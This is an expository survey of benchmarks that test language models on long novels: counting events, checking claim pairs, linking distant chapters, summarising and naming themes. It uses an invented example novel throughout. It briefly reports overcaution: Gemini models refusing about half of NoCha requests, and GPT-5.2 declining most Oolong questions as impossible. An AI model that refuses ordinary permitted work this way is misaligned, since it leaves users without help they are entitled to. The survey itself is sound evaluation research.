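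Sancheti and Rudinger (2025), in *Tracking Evolving Relationship Between Characters in Books*, asked several models to follow the relationship between two characters through a book, giving them information about the text at varying levels of detail. With no answer key, they measured how much the models agreed with each other and examined the shared answers by hand. They also had the models predict tropes, or stock story patterns. Agreement among models and humans was low to moderate. The models were sensitive to small changes in context and often relied on surface features of the text.

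Agreement may be low because the models track the relationship badly, or because readers can reasonably differ over it, as they would over whether Harriet gives up the house out of love or guilt. This design cannot fully separate the two causes. A question such as whether the two characters are on speaking terms in chapter 20 would have a firmer answer.

### Counting events in a long story

Counting questions have definite answers. To say how many letters Harriet writes, or whether she writes more often after her marriage, a model has to notice every letter, count each one only once, and place it in the right part of the book. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) contains questions of this kind about *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, improvising a story together and rolling dice to determine whether their characters' actions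 succeed.

An episode lasts four to five hours, and its transcript averages 55,000 tokens. Fans of the show have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand and checked each other's work, and their records serve as the answer key. Questions ask for facts such as the total number of rolls, the most common type of roll, or the number of cantrips (minor spells). Each question covers one to 24 episodes, or up to 1.3 million tokens.

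The transcripts pose some of the same difficulties as a novel. Players discuss a single spell for many turns or return to it much later, and they sometimes revise an event after it has happened, so the model must replace the earlier version. Unlike a novelist, the players also digress into jokes and arguments about the rules.

A numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75, off by two 0.56, and off by ten 0.06. The table gives average scores out of 100 across all question types.

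| Model | One episode (55K tokens) | Two episodes (118K) | Three episodes (175K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7 | 32.2 | 25.4 |

An average novel falls between two and three episodes in length. At that length even Gemini 3 Pro earned little more than half marks.

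Ignorance of the game is not the main cause of the low scores. When the researchers supplied lists of spells and types of roll, GPT-5 gained only 3.5 points on single episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 only 2.6. The models also did not remember the answers from training. Given only the episode numbers, the best single run answered 6 of 100 questions correctly, mostly by lucky guesses.

Bertsch and colleagues also gave GPT-5 an agentic retrieval system that could search the transcript by keyword and run code, for up to five steps. With this system, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower than it did with the full text on one episode, and 18 points lower on two episodes. A count needs dozens of scattered details, and five searches are unlikely to return them all.

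The artificial half of *Oolong* shows more clearly where the models fail. It consists of long lists of short items, such as news headlines or product reviews, each with a date and a user. Models must sort the items into categories and then answer questions such as whether one category became more common after a certain date. When the researchers printed the correct category next to every item, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models classified items well enough but lost most of their points when picking out the relevant ones and adding them up.

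More reasoning does not always help. At 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of these questions because its reasoning used up the whole output allowance. GPT-5.2 more often declined to answer, describing the task as impossible or impractical. It attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total.

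GPT-5.2 had done very well on MRCR, the test of picking out one of several identical requests, but that success evidently does not carry over to counting. *Oolong* reports no results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so it does not show how much better the models of late 2026 would count Harriet's letters.

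## Linking evidence from distant chapters

Explaining why a character acts is harder for a model than counting that character's letters. Each letter adds one to the total, but each passage relevant to a motive supplies a different part of the explanation, and the model has to work out how the parts fit together.

To explain why Harriet gives up her share of the house, a reader has to combine the burned letter in chapter 3 with Edwin's shout in chapter 40 that their father died without a word to him. The reader has to work out that Edwin's accusation is false, that Harriet knows this, and that she is to blame for his mistake, because the novel states none of it in the quarrel.

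A model that finds both chapters can still connect them wrongly. It might answer that Harriet gives way because the letter cancelled Edwin's debt and so restored his right to the house. That answer draws on the correct chapters and describes the letter accurately, but Harriet gives way out of guilt, not because she recognizes a legal claim.

Karpinska and colleagues found a failure of this kind with Kristen Perrin's mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder*. In the parts set in 1966, Emily Sparrow is pregnant by either John or Lord Gravesdown. Her baby, Laura, is adopted and later has a daughter, Annie. Late in the book, in the present day, John tells Annie that he is her grandfather, so he must be Laura's father. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro marked the claim that Emily was carrying John's child false because the text never explicitly names the father.

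### Checking claims about new novels

The claim about Emily comes from NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that readers wrote about 67 mostly new novels. In 2024, NoCha gave the first strong evidence that models struggle to link distant passages. The model receives the whole book and one claim, explains its reasoning in a paragraph and answers true or false. It judges the other claim of the pair in a separate request.

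The NoCha website gives a pair of claims about the fantasy novel *Tainted Cup*. In both, the character Nusis examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. In the true claim she cannot work out what type of portal the key opens, and in the false claim she can. The reader who wrote the pair explains that the object is really the cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify. One model's response to the true claim included the objection that the key did not come from the chest. Its response to the false claim did not, although both claims contained that detail.

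The table gives the scores of the six closed models that Karpinska and colleagues tested.

| Model | Both claims of a pair right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |

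The models did not all attempt the same pairs. Some books were too long for the GPT models, and the two Gemini models refused about 48% of requests, probably because of copyright. On the 354 pairs that all six attempted, GPT-4o still led with 58.2%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 50.8%.

None of the five open models got both claims right in more than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from random guessing. A model that heavily favours one answer falls below that rate, because marking every claim true gets half the claims right but no complete pair. With a simplified prompt, the small open model Gemma-10M correctly labelled 77.5% of the true claims but 18.7% of the false ones, and got both right in 7.5% of pairs.

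GPT-4o had no such leaning, but the pair score doesn't show the pattern in its errors. It attempted 617 pairs and got 344 right. Its totals for true and false claims imply that in only 15 pairs did it get both claims wrong, calling the true one false and the false one true. In the other 258 it gave both claims the same label, either accepting two claims that contradict each other or rejecting both.

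Finding passages was not the main obstacle. On a standard needle-in-a-haystack test of about the same length, a slightly earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100%, and Command R, one of the open models that failed on NoCha, had scored 98%.

Karpinska and colleagues also compared pairs by how much evidence they require. Across the closed models, accuracy was 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough to judge the pair, 47.6% when a reader needed a longer passage, and 41.6% when the pair required reasoning over the whole book. The sample is small, with 82 attempts in the one- or two-sentence group, so the 18-point gap between that group and the whole-book group is approximate. The models failed on four pairs in ten even when the evidence was in a sentence or two, so a large part of NoCha's difficulty has nothing to do with linking chapters.

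The closed models' scores also varied by genre, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, where the author invents much of the world. In a story set in Victorian England, a model can draw on training data about inheritance or servants, but the rules of an invented world exist only in the book. Length doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. Karpinska and colleagues point out that readers may also have written harder claims about some genres than others.

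Four of the books are short-story collections, so the researchers could directly test the effect of surrounding text. They gave models either the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens, or only the story that a claim concerned. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole collection. Scores for the other Claude model and the GPT models fell less, but still substantially, and scores for the Gemini models fell little.

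### How well people do

Human readers agreed with the original label on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. This figure counts single claims and the models' main scores count pairs, so the two are not directly comparable. If a reader's errors on the two claims of a pair are independent, the chance of getting both right is

0.974 × 0.974 = 0.949,

or about 95%. A second calculation does without the assumption. If the 152 claims form 76 complete pairs, four errors spoil at least two pairs and at most four, so human pair accuracy lies between 94.7% and 97.4%.

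The same multiplication overestimates the models' accuracy on pairs. For GPT-4o it gives 0.775 × 0.759, or 58.8%, but the measured figure is 55.8%. For the other five closed models it is about two to six points too high, because they too tended to give both claims in a pair the same label. People scored much higher than GPT-4o, with about 95% against 55.8% on pairs and 97.4% against 76.7% on single claims.

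Reasoning models have become better at linking evidence from distant chapters. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led the NoCha ranking with 67.4% by February 2025. In August 2025, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had largely solved the public part of NoCha. That part consists of classic novels, which were probably in the models' training data, so the result is weak evidence about new books.

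### Teaching a small model to check claims

Pham and colleagues tried to train models directly to link evidence from distant chapters. Readers charge about $1.70 to write a claim, so the researchers had models write 19,000 claims about 479 out-of-copyright books. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole book and asked for claims with explanations, only 26.9% of a sample of 52 claims were free of errors, and 28.9% cited the wrong chapters.

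Claude turned each chapter into an outline of its main events and characters, which shortened a book of 90,000 tokens to under 9,000. It then wrote new claims from the outlines, with a short summary of the whole book for context. In a sample of 66 claims, 83.3% had no errors and 4.6% cited the wrong chapters. Half of the claims concerned a single chapter, and half connected events from at least two.

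The researchers fine-tuned three small models on these claims, with the full book in the context window. The table shows pair accuracy before and after training.

| Model | New claims of the same kind, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong-512K-8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

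The jump from 28% to 76% shows that a small model can learn to check the kind of claims it trained on, even about books it did not train on. On claims written by human readers, all three ended only about seven points above chance. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to the outlines, which keep the main events and drop details that readers notice. An outline of chapter 3 of the Cole novel would surely record that Harriet burns a letter, but it might leave out that Dorcas sees the fire. A claim that depends on Dorcas as a witness could not come from that outline.

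Training on claims about single chapters also worked better than training on claims that connect chapters, even when the test claims connected chapters. The difference was only 4.2 points. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that models of this size cannot yet learn from the harder examples. After training, the Qwen model still misjudged far more false claims than true ones (97 against 37). It most often overlooked a changed event, followed by a changed person, such as a claim naming Dorcas where the book has Harriet.

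### More passages, more failures

NoCha's pairs differ in many ways besides the amount of evidence they need. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of passages needed to answer a question. The researchers took paragraphs from 83 out-of-copyright novels and had GPT-4o write a question about one paragraph. They then added a second paragraph that shared a keyword with the first, such as a character's name, and had GPT-4o rewrite the question so that answering it required both. They repeated this step for three and four paragraphs. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 then answered 4,000 of these questions with a continuous stretch of the novel in the context window. The table gives the seven models' average accuracy.

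| Paragraphs needed | 64,000 tokens of text | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 83.5% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

Going from one paragraph to four lowered scores by about 12 or 13 points at every length, and doubling the text lowered them by about five. OpenAI's o1 did best on the hardest questions, scoring 78.8%.

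The losses in the table come from having to find the relevant paragraphs in a long text, not from having to combine them. When the researchers supplied only the relevant paragraphs, the models averaged 94.2% on questions that needed one paragraph and 93.2% on questions that needed four. The researchers also removed every question that any of the seven models got wrong in this condition, so all seven could answer every remaining question when given only the relevant paragraphs.

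The links in these questions are also easier to follow than those in a plot. Every paragraph in a chain contains the same keyword, so a model that has found one can search for that keyword to find the others. If the model were independently as likely to fail on each paragraph as on a one-paragraph question, its accuracy on four-paragraph questions at 128,000 tokens would be 0.817 to the fourth power, or 45%, well below the actual 68.9%.

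### Seven ways for evidence to fit together

*WILDTRACE*, a test released in July 2026, builds its questions from connections already present in long documents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the documents into overlapping windows, recorded the people, events and dates in each window, and linked the records where the text supported a connection. They wrote a question only after finding a set of passages that jointly support an answer. The sources are 214 English technical incident reports, lesser-known works of English fiction and Chinese literary texts.

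The researchers dropped any candidate question that a model could answer without the document, which removed 38% of the candidates. They also removed the supporting passages one at a time and rejected a question if the remaining passages were enough to answer it. Of the 3,506 candidates, 481 survived. As a final check, the researchers gave strong models all the relevant passages to make sure that the question had an answer.

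Each question belongs to one of seven kinds, according to how its evidence fits together. The example questions in the table come from the Cole novel. Chen and colleagues report the averages for all 18 systems, and the averages for the best six are calculated from their scores by length and kind.

| Kind | Example question | All 18 systems | Best six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection: find what meets several conditions | Which woman saw the fire, married in Thornby and lost her husband in Leeds? | 70% | 85% |
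| Comparison: set two cases side by side | How do Harriet and Dorcas differ in what they do with their knowledge of the letter? | 61% | 77% |
| Forward chain: follow consequences step by step | How does the burning of the letter lead to Edwin's outburst? | 53–54% | 70% |
| Abductive: infer an unstated explanation | What explains Harriet's sudden surrender? | 53–54% | 69% |
| Temporal: put events in order | Which came first, Dorcas's wedding or the scene that Harriet remembers in chapter 38? | 53–54% | 68% |
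| Causal: gather the contributors to an outcome | Which events together make Edwin bitter? | 53–54% | 68% |
| Counterfactual: work out what would have followed | What would have changed in chapter 40 if Dorcas had written to Edwin? | 49% | 64% |

Scores on intersections and counterfactuals differ by 21 points, both among the best six systems and across all 18. To answer a counterfactual, a model has to keep what happened separate from what would have happened, and change only what depends on the altered event. For example, if Dorcas had written, Edwin would have known about the letter, but he would still have been abroad for years.

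Part of the gap may come from how the questions are worded. An intersection question can list its conditions, which gives the model words to search for. The question writers had to avoid naming the hidden explanation in an abductive question, or the point where events diverge in a counterfactual one, because the model has to find it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall (75.3%), followed by Claude Opus 4.8 (72.6%), GPT-5.5 (71.0%), GLM-5.2 (70.9%) and Qwen3.7-Max (70.1%). The other four models' margins of error overlap with Gemini's, so the order at the top is uncertain. English fiction was about as hard as incident reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on the fiction and 77.7% on the reports, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the fiction.

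Scores on WILDTRACE rose quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5.4 scored 62.2%, almost nine points below GPT-5.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.4%, about 14 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 18 systems all predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models probably score higher.

### Two slandered innocents, 670,000 tokens apart

Chen and colleagues describe one question in full, which requires comparing two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. The source, which they call a novel, is a literary text of about 950,000 tokens. Its file name and characters suggest that it comes from Ellen Wood's *Johnny Ludlow* stories, so it is probably several volumes of linked tales.

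In one episode, about 9% of the way through, Jack Tanerton goes to sea on the *Rose of Delhi*. Aunt Dean burns the Rector's letter forbidding the voyage and Jack's farewell letter. Jack never receives the refusal, but everyone believes he defied it, and he nearly loses his inheritance.

The other episode begins about 80% of the way through, some 670,000 tokens later. Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof that she is married. James West then returns with a marriage certificate from Bristol. He had written to her in Ireland and been wounded in battle, so his silence did not mean he had deserted her.

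A complete answer has to explain how the two cases differ. Aunt Dean makes Jack look guilty by deliberately destroying letters. Mamie looks guilty because she lacks a document and James's attempts to reach her fail, until the certificate clears her. The table gives four systems' scores on this question.

| System | Score | What the answer contained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 | Both episodes and the difference between them |
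| GPT-5.1 | 45.7 | Parts of Jack's story, without the full reversal in Mamie's |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 36.7 | Both episodes, merged into one general misunderstanding |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0 | No answer, because the text exceeded its window |

Qwen3.7-Plus identified the theme that the episodes share but missed the mechanism that distinguishes them. Finding more passages cannot correct this kind of mistake. A reader would make a similar one about the Cole novel by attributing Edwin and Harriet's quarrel to poor communication.

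GPT-5.1's low score is harder to interpret because the text exceeds its 400,000-token window. If the testers cut off the end to make it fit, the model never received Mamie's story, and its score is weak evidence of how well it can compare the two tales. The question also connects tales that don't affect each other. Comparing them requires a model to keep two plots distinct, whereas explaining Harriet's surrender requires it to trace how one event caused another much later.

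### What the score leaves out

MiniMax-M2.7 got zero on this question because the text was too long for its context window and the testers never sent it the full prompt. The evaluation software handled long inputs separately for each system, so texts that were too long may not have meant an automatic zero for every model. Only 210 of the 481 questions concern sources of up to 256,000 tokens, so a model with a 256,000-token window that got zero on all longer sources could score at most 44%. MiniMax-M2.7's overall score of 28.9% therefore cannot be read as a measure of reasoning alone.

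The six best systems could handle the long texts, so their scores show the effect of length more clearly. The table combines these scores across the seven kinds of question, weighted by the number of questions of each kind.

| Length of source in tokens | Questions | Average of the best six |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 90 | 85% |
| 128,000–181,000 | 59 | 70% |
| 181,000–256,000 | 61 | 70% |
| 256,000–362,000 | 58 | 67% |
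| 362,000–512,000 | 59 | 71% |
| 512,000–724,000 | 58 | 62% |
| 724,000–1,000,000 | 93 | 71% |

Chen and colleagues describe a gradual decline across the systems, with some recoveries and no sudden collapse. Scores for the best six systems drop most just past 128,000 tokens, about the length of an average novel, and do not fall steadily after that. Each row uses different sources and questions, so some of the differences may come from the material. Scores also vary a great deal within a row. A statistical model that included the system, the length, the kind of question and the type of source explained only 35% of the variation between answers.

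Three other language models grade the answers, and the final score is the average of their marks. Each grader gets the question, the answer and a list of the facts and connections that earn points, but not the source. An answer that contains every listed point can therefore include an invented detail without losing marks.

Chen and colleagues had one grader mark 124 answers again with the supporting passages in view. The average score rose by 3.6 points, so the usual method of grading without the passages does not inflate scores overall, but 6% of the answers lost 20 points or more. In a separate check on 60 answers, two human experts agreed closely with the graders (a correlation of about 0.85). The scores are thus a reasonable guide to how systems compare, but are less reliable for any single answer.

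### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A true/false test has a related weakness, because a model can give the right label for a bad reason. PRELUDE measures how often this happens. The model reads a short invented story about a character's life before the book begins and judges whether it is consistent with the book. In one story about Abbé Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, he travels to India, studies an ancient medical text and becomes expert in poisons. Human readers marked it inconsistent, because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel and does not speak Hindi. No single sentence rules the story out, so a reader has to consider everything Faria does.

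Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent pasts for 40 characters from 13 novels. Four people who knew the books well then labelled the 795 examples. In 88% of them, the evidence lay in more than one part of the book. The labellers generally agreed, though some cases depended on how a reader understood a character.

Three other readers then judged 100 of the examples. The researchers also checked by hand whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound. The table compares the readers with several systems.

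| Reader or system | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the book | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the book | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, with web search | 63% | 51% |

The systems in the two rows directly below the human readers relied on what they had retained of the novels from training. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 20,000 tokens of excerpts, and Deep Research could search the web for what others had written. No system read a whole novel, so the results do not measure full-text reading. A simple score can also be misleading, because a model that worked out 43% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 72%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

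People rarely got the right answer by accident. Yu and colleagues found that readers formed a hypothesis, looked for passages to confirm or refute it, and then formed another. Most of the readers' errors came from tiredness or forgetting part of the book, and they could correct these on a second look.

Models that have the whole book also give wrong reasons for correct answers. Three of NoCha's researchers checked the explanations models gave when they correctly labeled claims about seven novels the researchers had read. Claude 3 Opus did best, with errors in 16.9% of its explanations, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4o and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that Grace, a character in Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, asks Levi to help her dispose of a body. In the book, she asks his brother Tyson. As evidence, the model quoted a sentence in which Tyson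 seizes her by the neck, but that sentence is not in the book.

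## Summarising a novel and naming its themes

A request for a summary, unlike a test question or a true/false claim, does not indicate what to look for in a novel. The model has to select which of several hundred events matter, and no single passage contains the answer. In the Cole novel, the burned letter belongs in the summary because of a quarrel 37 chapters later. Dorcas's wedding can probably be left out, even if it takes up a whole chapter.

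A summary can fail without containing a false sentence if it leaves out something important. Good readers would also write different summaries of the same book, so there is no single correct one to check against. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by asking for summaries that answer set questions. GPT-4o writes each question from a 4,000-token passage and a list of the passage's key facts, so a checker can count how many of those facts an answer includes. But the question also shows the model what matters, and deciding that is what makes an ordinary summary hard. Other researchers have counted faults in ordinary summaries, or compared how much space models and people give to each part of a book.

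### Three ways to summarise a book

*BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods for summarising books that do not fit in the context window. In hierarchical merging, a program cuts the book into chunks, and the model summarises each chunk, then repeatedly merges neighbouring summaries until one remains. The Cole novel makes about 90 chunks of 2,048 tokens.

Most errors arise in the first step, when the model summarises each chunk without seeing the rest of the book. If it sees only the quarrel, it might write that Harriet gives up her share after an argument about the sale, and leave out Edwin's remark about their father because it looks like an ordinary insult. When it later merges the summaries, it has the burned letter and Harriet's decision to give up her share, but nothing that connects them.

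In incremental updating, the model processes the chunks in order and revises a single running summary after each one. It has to select what to keep before it has processed the ending. Whenever the summary exceeds a limit, 900 tokens in most of the experiments, the model compresses it. About 65 chunks separate the burning from the quarrel, so the letter has to stay in the summary through about 65 updates.

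A model with a large enough context window can summarise a whole novel in one pass. It can still give a passage too little attention, and it produces no intermediate summaries that a reader could check to find where a detail was lost.

Merging also carries false statements from early summaries into later ones, when the model no longer has the original text to correct them. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave the model passages from the book at each merge. They tested two Llama 3.1 models on 194 literary works published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens. Keeping the summaries and adding the most important sentences of the original as evidence gave the best results overall.

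### Confusing sentences

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 use both methods to summarise 100 recent books, including some memoirs and other non-fiction. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without the books, marked every confusing passage and wrote down the question it raised. They marked 840 passages in the summaries from updating and 353 in those from merging. The table shows the eight kinds of error, with invented examples from the Cole novel and the number of errors per 100 sentences.

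| Error | Example | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details about a person or thing | Dorcas appears with no word on who she is | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Missing details about an event | A letter burns, with no word on what was in it | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing cause | Harriet gives up her share for no stated reason | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump | The story moves from the fire straight to Leeds | 2.2 | 1.6 |
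| Repetition | The quarrel appears twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Unimportant detail | The weather at Dorcas's wedding | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | Edwin is abroad and in the house on the same day | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear language | "He" could be Edwin or his father | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The researchers then had GPT-4 look for the same errors, and scored each summary by its share of error-free sentences. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 by merging and 78.6 by updating. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, its updating score rose to 90.9. The average book in the set has 190,000 tokens, so the larger chunks cut the number of updates from about 93 to three.

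Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 had the book, so this score measures only whether a summary is easy to follow, and a clear account of the wrong plot could score 100. Claude 2 with the large chunks was among the highest scorers, but its summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the first generation's entire story.

### False statements and omissions

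In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 readers to check summaries against 26 works of fiction published in 2023 or 2024. Each reader had already read one or more of the books. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims for the readers to label. Checking the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours. The table gives the results, with the number of each kind of claim calculated from its share.

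| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims per summary | False | Partly true | Summaries with important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 21.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 23.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 65% |

The books average 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus received most of them whole, and its results come close to a test of summarising in one pass. It made one false claim for every two summaries, but readers found something important missing from half of its summaries. Across all the models, just five of the 130 summaries contained only accurate claims.

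Most false claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. In one, a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, but she never does so in the book. The scene is plausible, and no single sentence in the novel contradicts it. A reader had to reason from indirect evidence to reject about half the false claims, including this one.

Between a third and two thirds of the summaries, depending on the model, left out a key event, which was the most common omission. Readers also complained that at least 20% of the Claude 3 Opus summaries gave the ending too much weight at the expense of the beginning, compared with 7.7% for GPT-4 Turbo.

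### More room for the ending

Newer models still favour endings when they summarise novels. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes, to show where in the book the summary's material comes from. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Too Long, Didn't Model*, had compared a model's summaries only with other summaries by the same model.

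Every model summarised each novel with and without its text. When the models had the text, the chapters they described were on average 57% of the way through the book, compared with 54% for Wikipedia's editors and 53% for models given only the title and author. The average gap between models with the text and the editors is modest, about a chapter and a half in a fifty-chapter novel, but for some models, including GPT-5.4, much of it came from a spike in coverage of the final part of the book. Llama 4 Scout instead focused more on the beginnings of novels.

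Emphasising the ending can be reasonable, since endings often resolve the plot and Wikipedia's editors are only one group of readers, but it does harm when it leaves too little room for earlier causes. Models given the text omitted 27% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for the human editors. GPT-5.4 omitted only 17%, averaged over summaries written with and without the text, partly because its summaries were longer than the editors'.

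Hicke and colleagues also examined the attention of one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised four novels. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter that received the most attention as the model wrote a summary sentence was one described in that sentence about 90% of the time. In *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, the figure was about 30%. The model evidently attended to the relevant chapters less reliably in the longer book, but four novels are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between them.

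For some famous works, a model's summary from memory can be judged more complete than its summary from the text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics from memory and from the full text, five times each, and had the same two models judge which summary in each pair was more complete. Summaries from the full text won for most of the works, but summaries from memory won most comparisons for *Ulysses* and some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The researchers suspect that the models struggled with the middle of such long texts. Because the judges looked for completeness and did not have the books, a summary with invented events could win.

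### Can a model catch a false summary?

Human checking costs about $40 per summary, so Kim and colleagues also tested models as checkers. Claude 3 Opus, with the whole book in its context window, did best, but it scored only 58 out of 100 at identifying false claims. The measure penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests this ability at four lengths. It uses 29 Chinese novels and chapters from English books. People summarised each chapter, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed the summaries of consecutive chapters into one of 900 to 1,500 words. Models made false versions of the human summaries by adding errors such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an invented event. The test also includes summaries that models wrote from the text, which three other models judged true or false. Two people then checked 204 of the 600 test summaries. The table gives accuracy averaged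 over true and false summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

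The researchers describe a downward trend in performance with length, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results show none. The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so GPT-5.2's drop at 100,000 tokens could be due to chance. Even the best model misjudged about one summary in six. The open models the researchers ran themselves have at most 32 billion parameters, and the test includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

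Models repeatedly rejected accurate summaries because they failed to match a general statement to the series of specific actions or conversations it covered. This matters for themes because a statement of theme is the same kind of generalisation.

### Naming a theme and showing how it develops

A theme is a concern that runs through a book, such as guilt or forgiveness. A model can name one without reading the book, because "a story of guilt and forgiveness" would fit the blurb of the Cole novel and those of many other family novels. GPT-4's summary of *A History of Burning* contained sentences of this sort, about characters whose resilience carries them through the complexities of life and love. Chang and colleagues found these sentences vague and often repetitive, but they would be hard to prove false.

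To show how the theme develops, a model would have to argue, for example, that Harriet's guilt begins with the burning in chapter 3, returns when she remembers Dorcas at the grate in chapter 38, and makes her give way in chapter 40. A reader can check whether each passage exists, appears where the model places it and concerns guilt, and whether the sequence supports the argument. The order matters because chapter 38 only recalls the earlier scene. A model that mistook the memory for a new event would have Harriet burn the letter two chapters before the quarrel, and its interpretation would leave out the many years she hid the burning.

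There seems to be no published test of how well language models summarise whole novels and name their themes. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) surveyed 78 tests of narrative understanding, estimated that they capture only 27% of the relevant tasks well, and found almost nothing on style, perspective or the way a story reveals information. Existing studies of theme and interpretation each cover only part of the problem.

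*Tell, Don't Show* (2025) presents a method for naming themes. Language models retell literary passages in more abstract terms, and a program sorts the retellings into topics. The researchers compare these topics with themes and tags from book websites. Because the method works passage by passage, it can label a scene "guilt" but cannot show how a character's guilt changes.

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine skilled writers to rate model-written summaries of their own unpublished stories, including whether each summary analysed the themes correctly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produced excellent summaries about half the time, but they struggled with subtext and unreliable narrators. Other models' ratings of the summaries did not match the writers' well. The stories had fewer than 10,000 tokens, so length was not the main obstacle.

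Even a reader who knows a novel well can find it hard to document a theme. One reader in the study by Kim and colleagues could tell at once whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it because the themes were mostly implicit.

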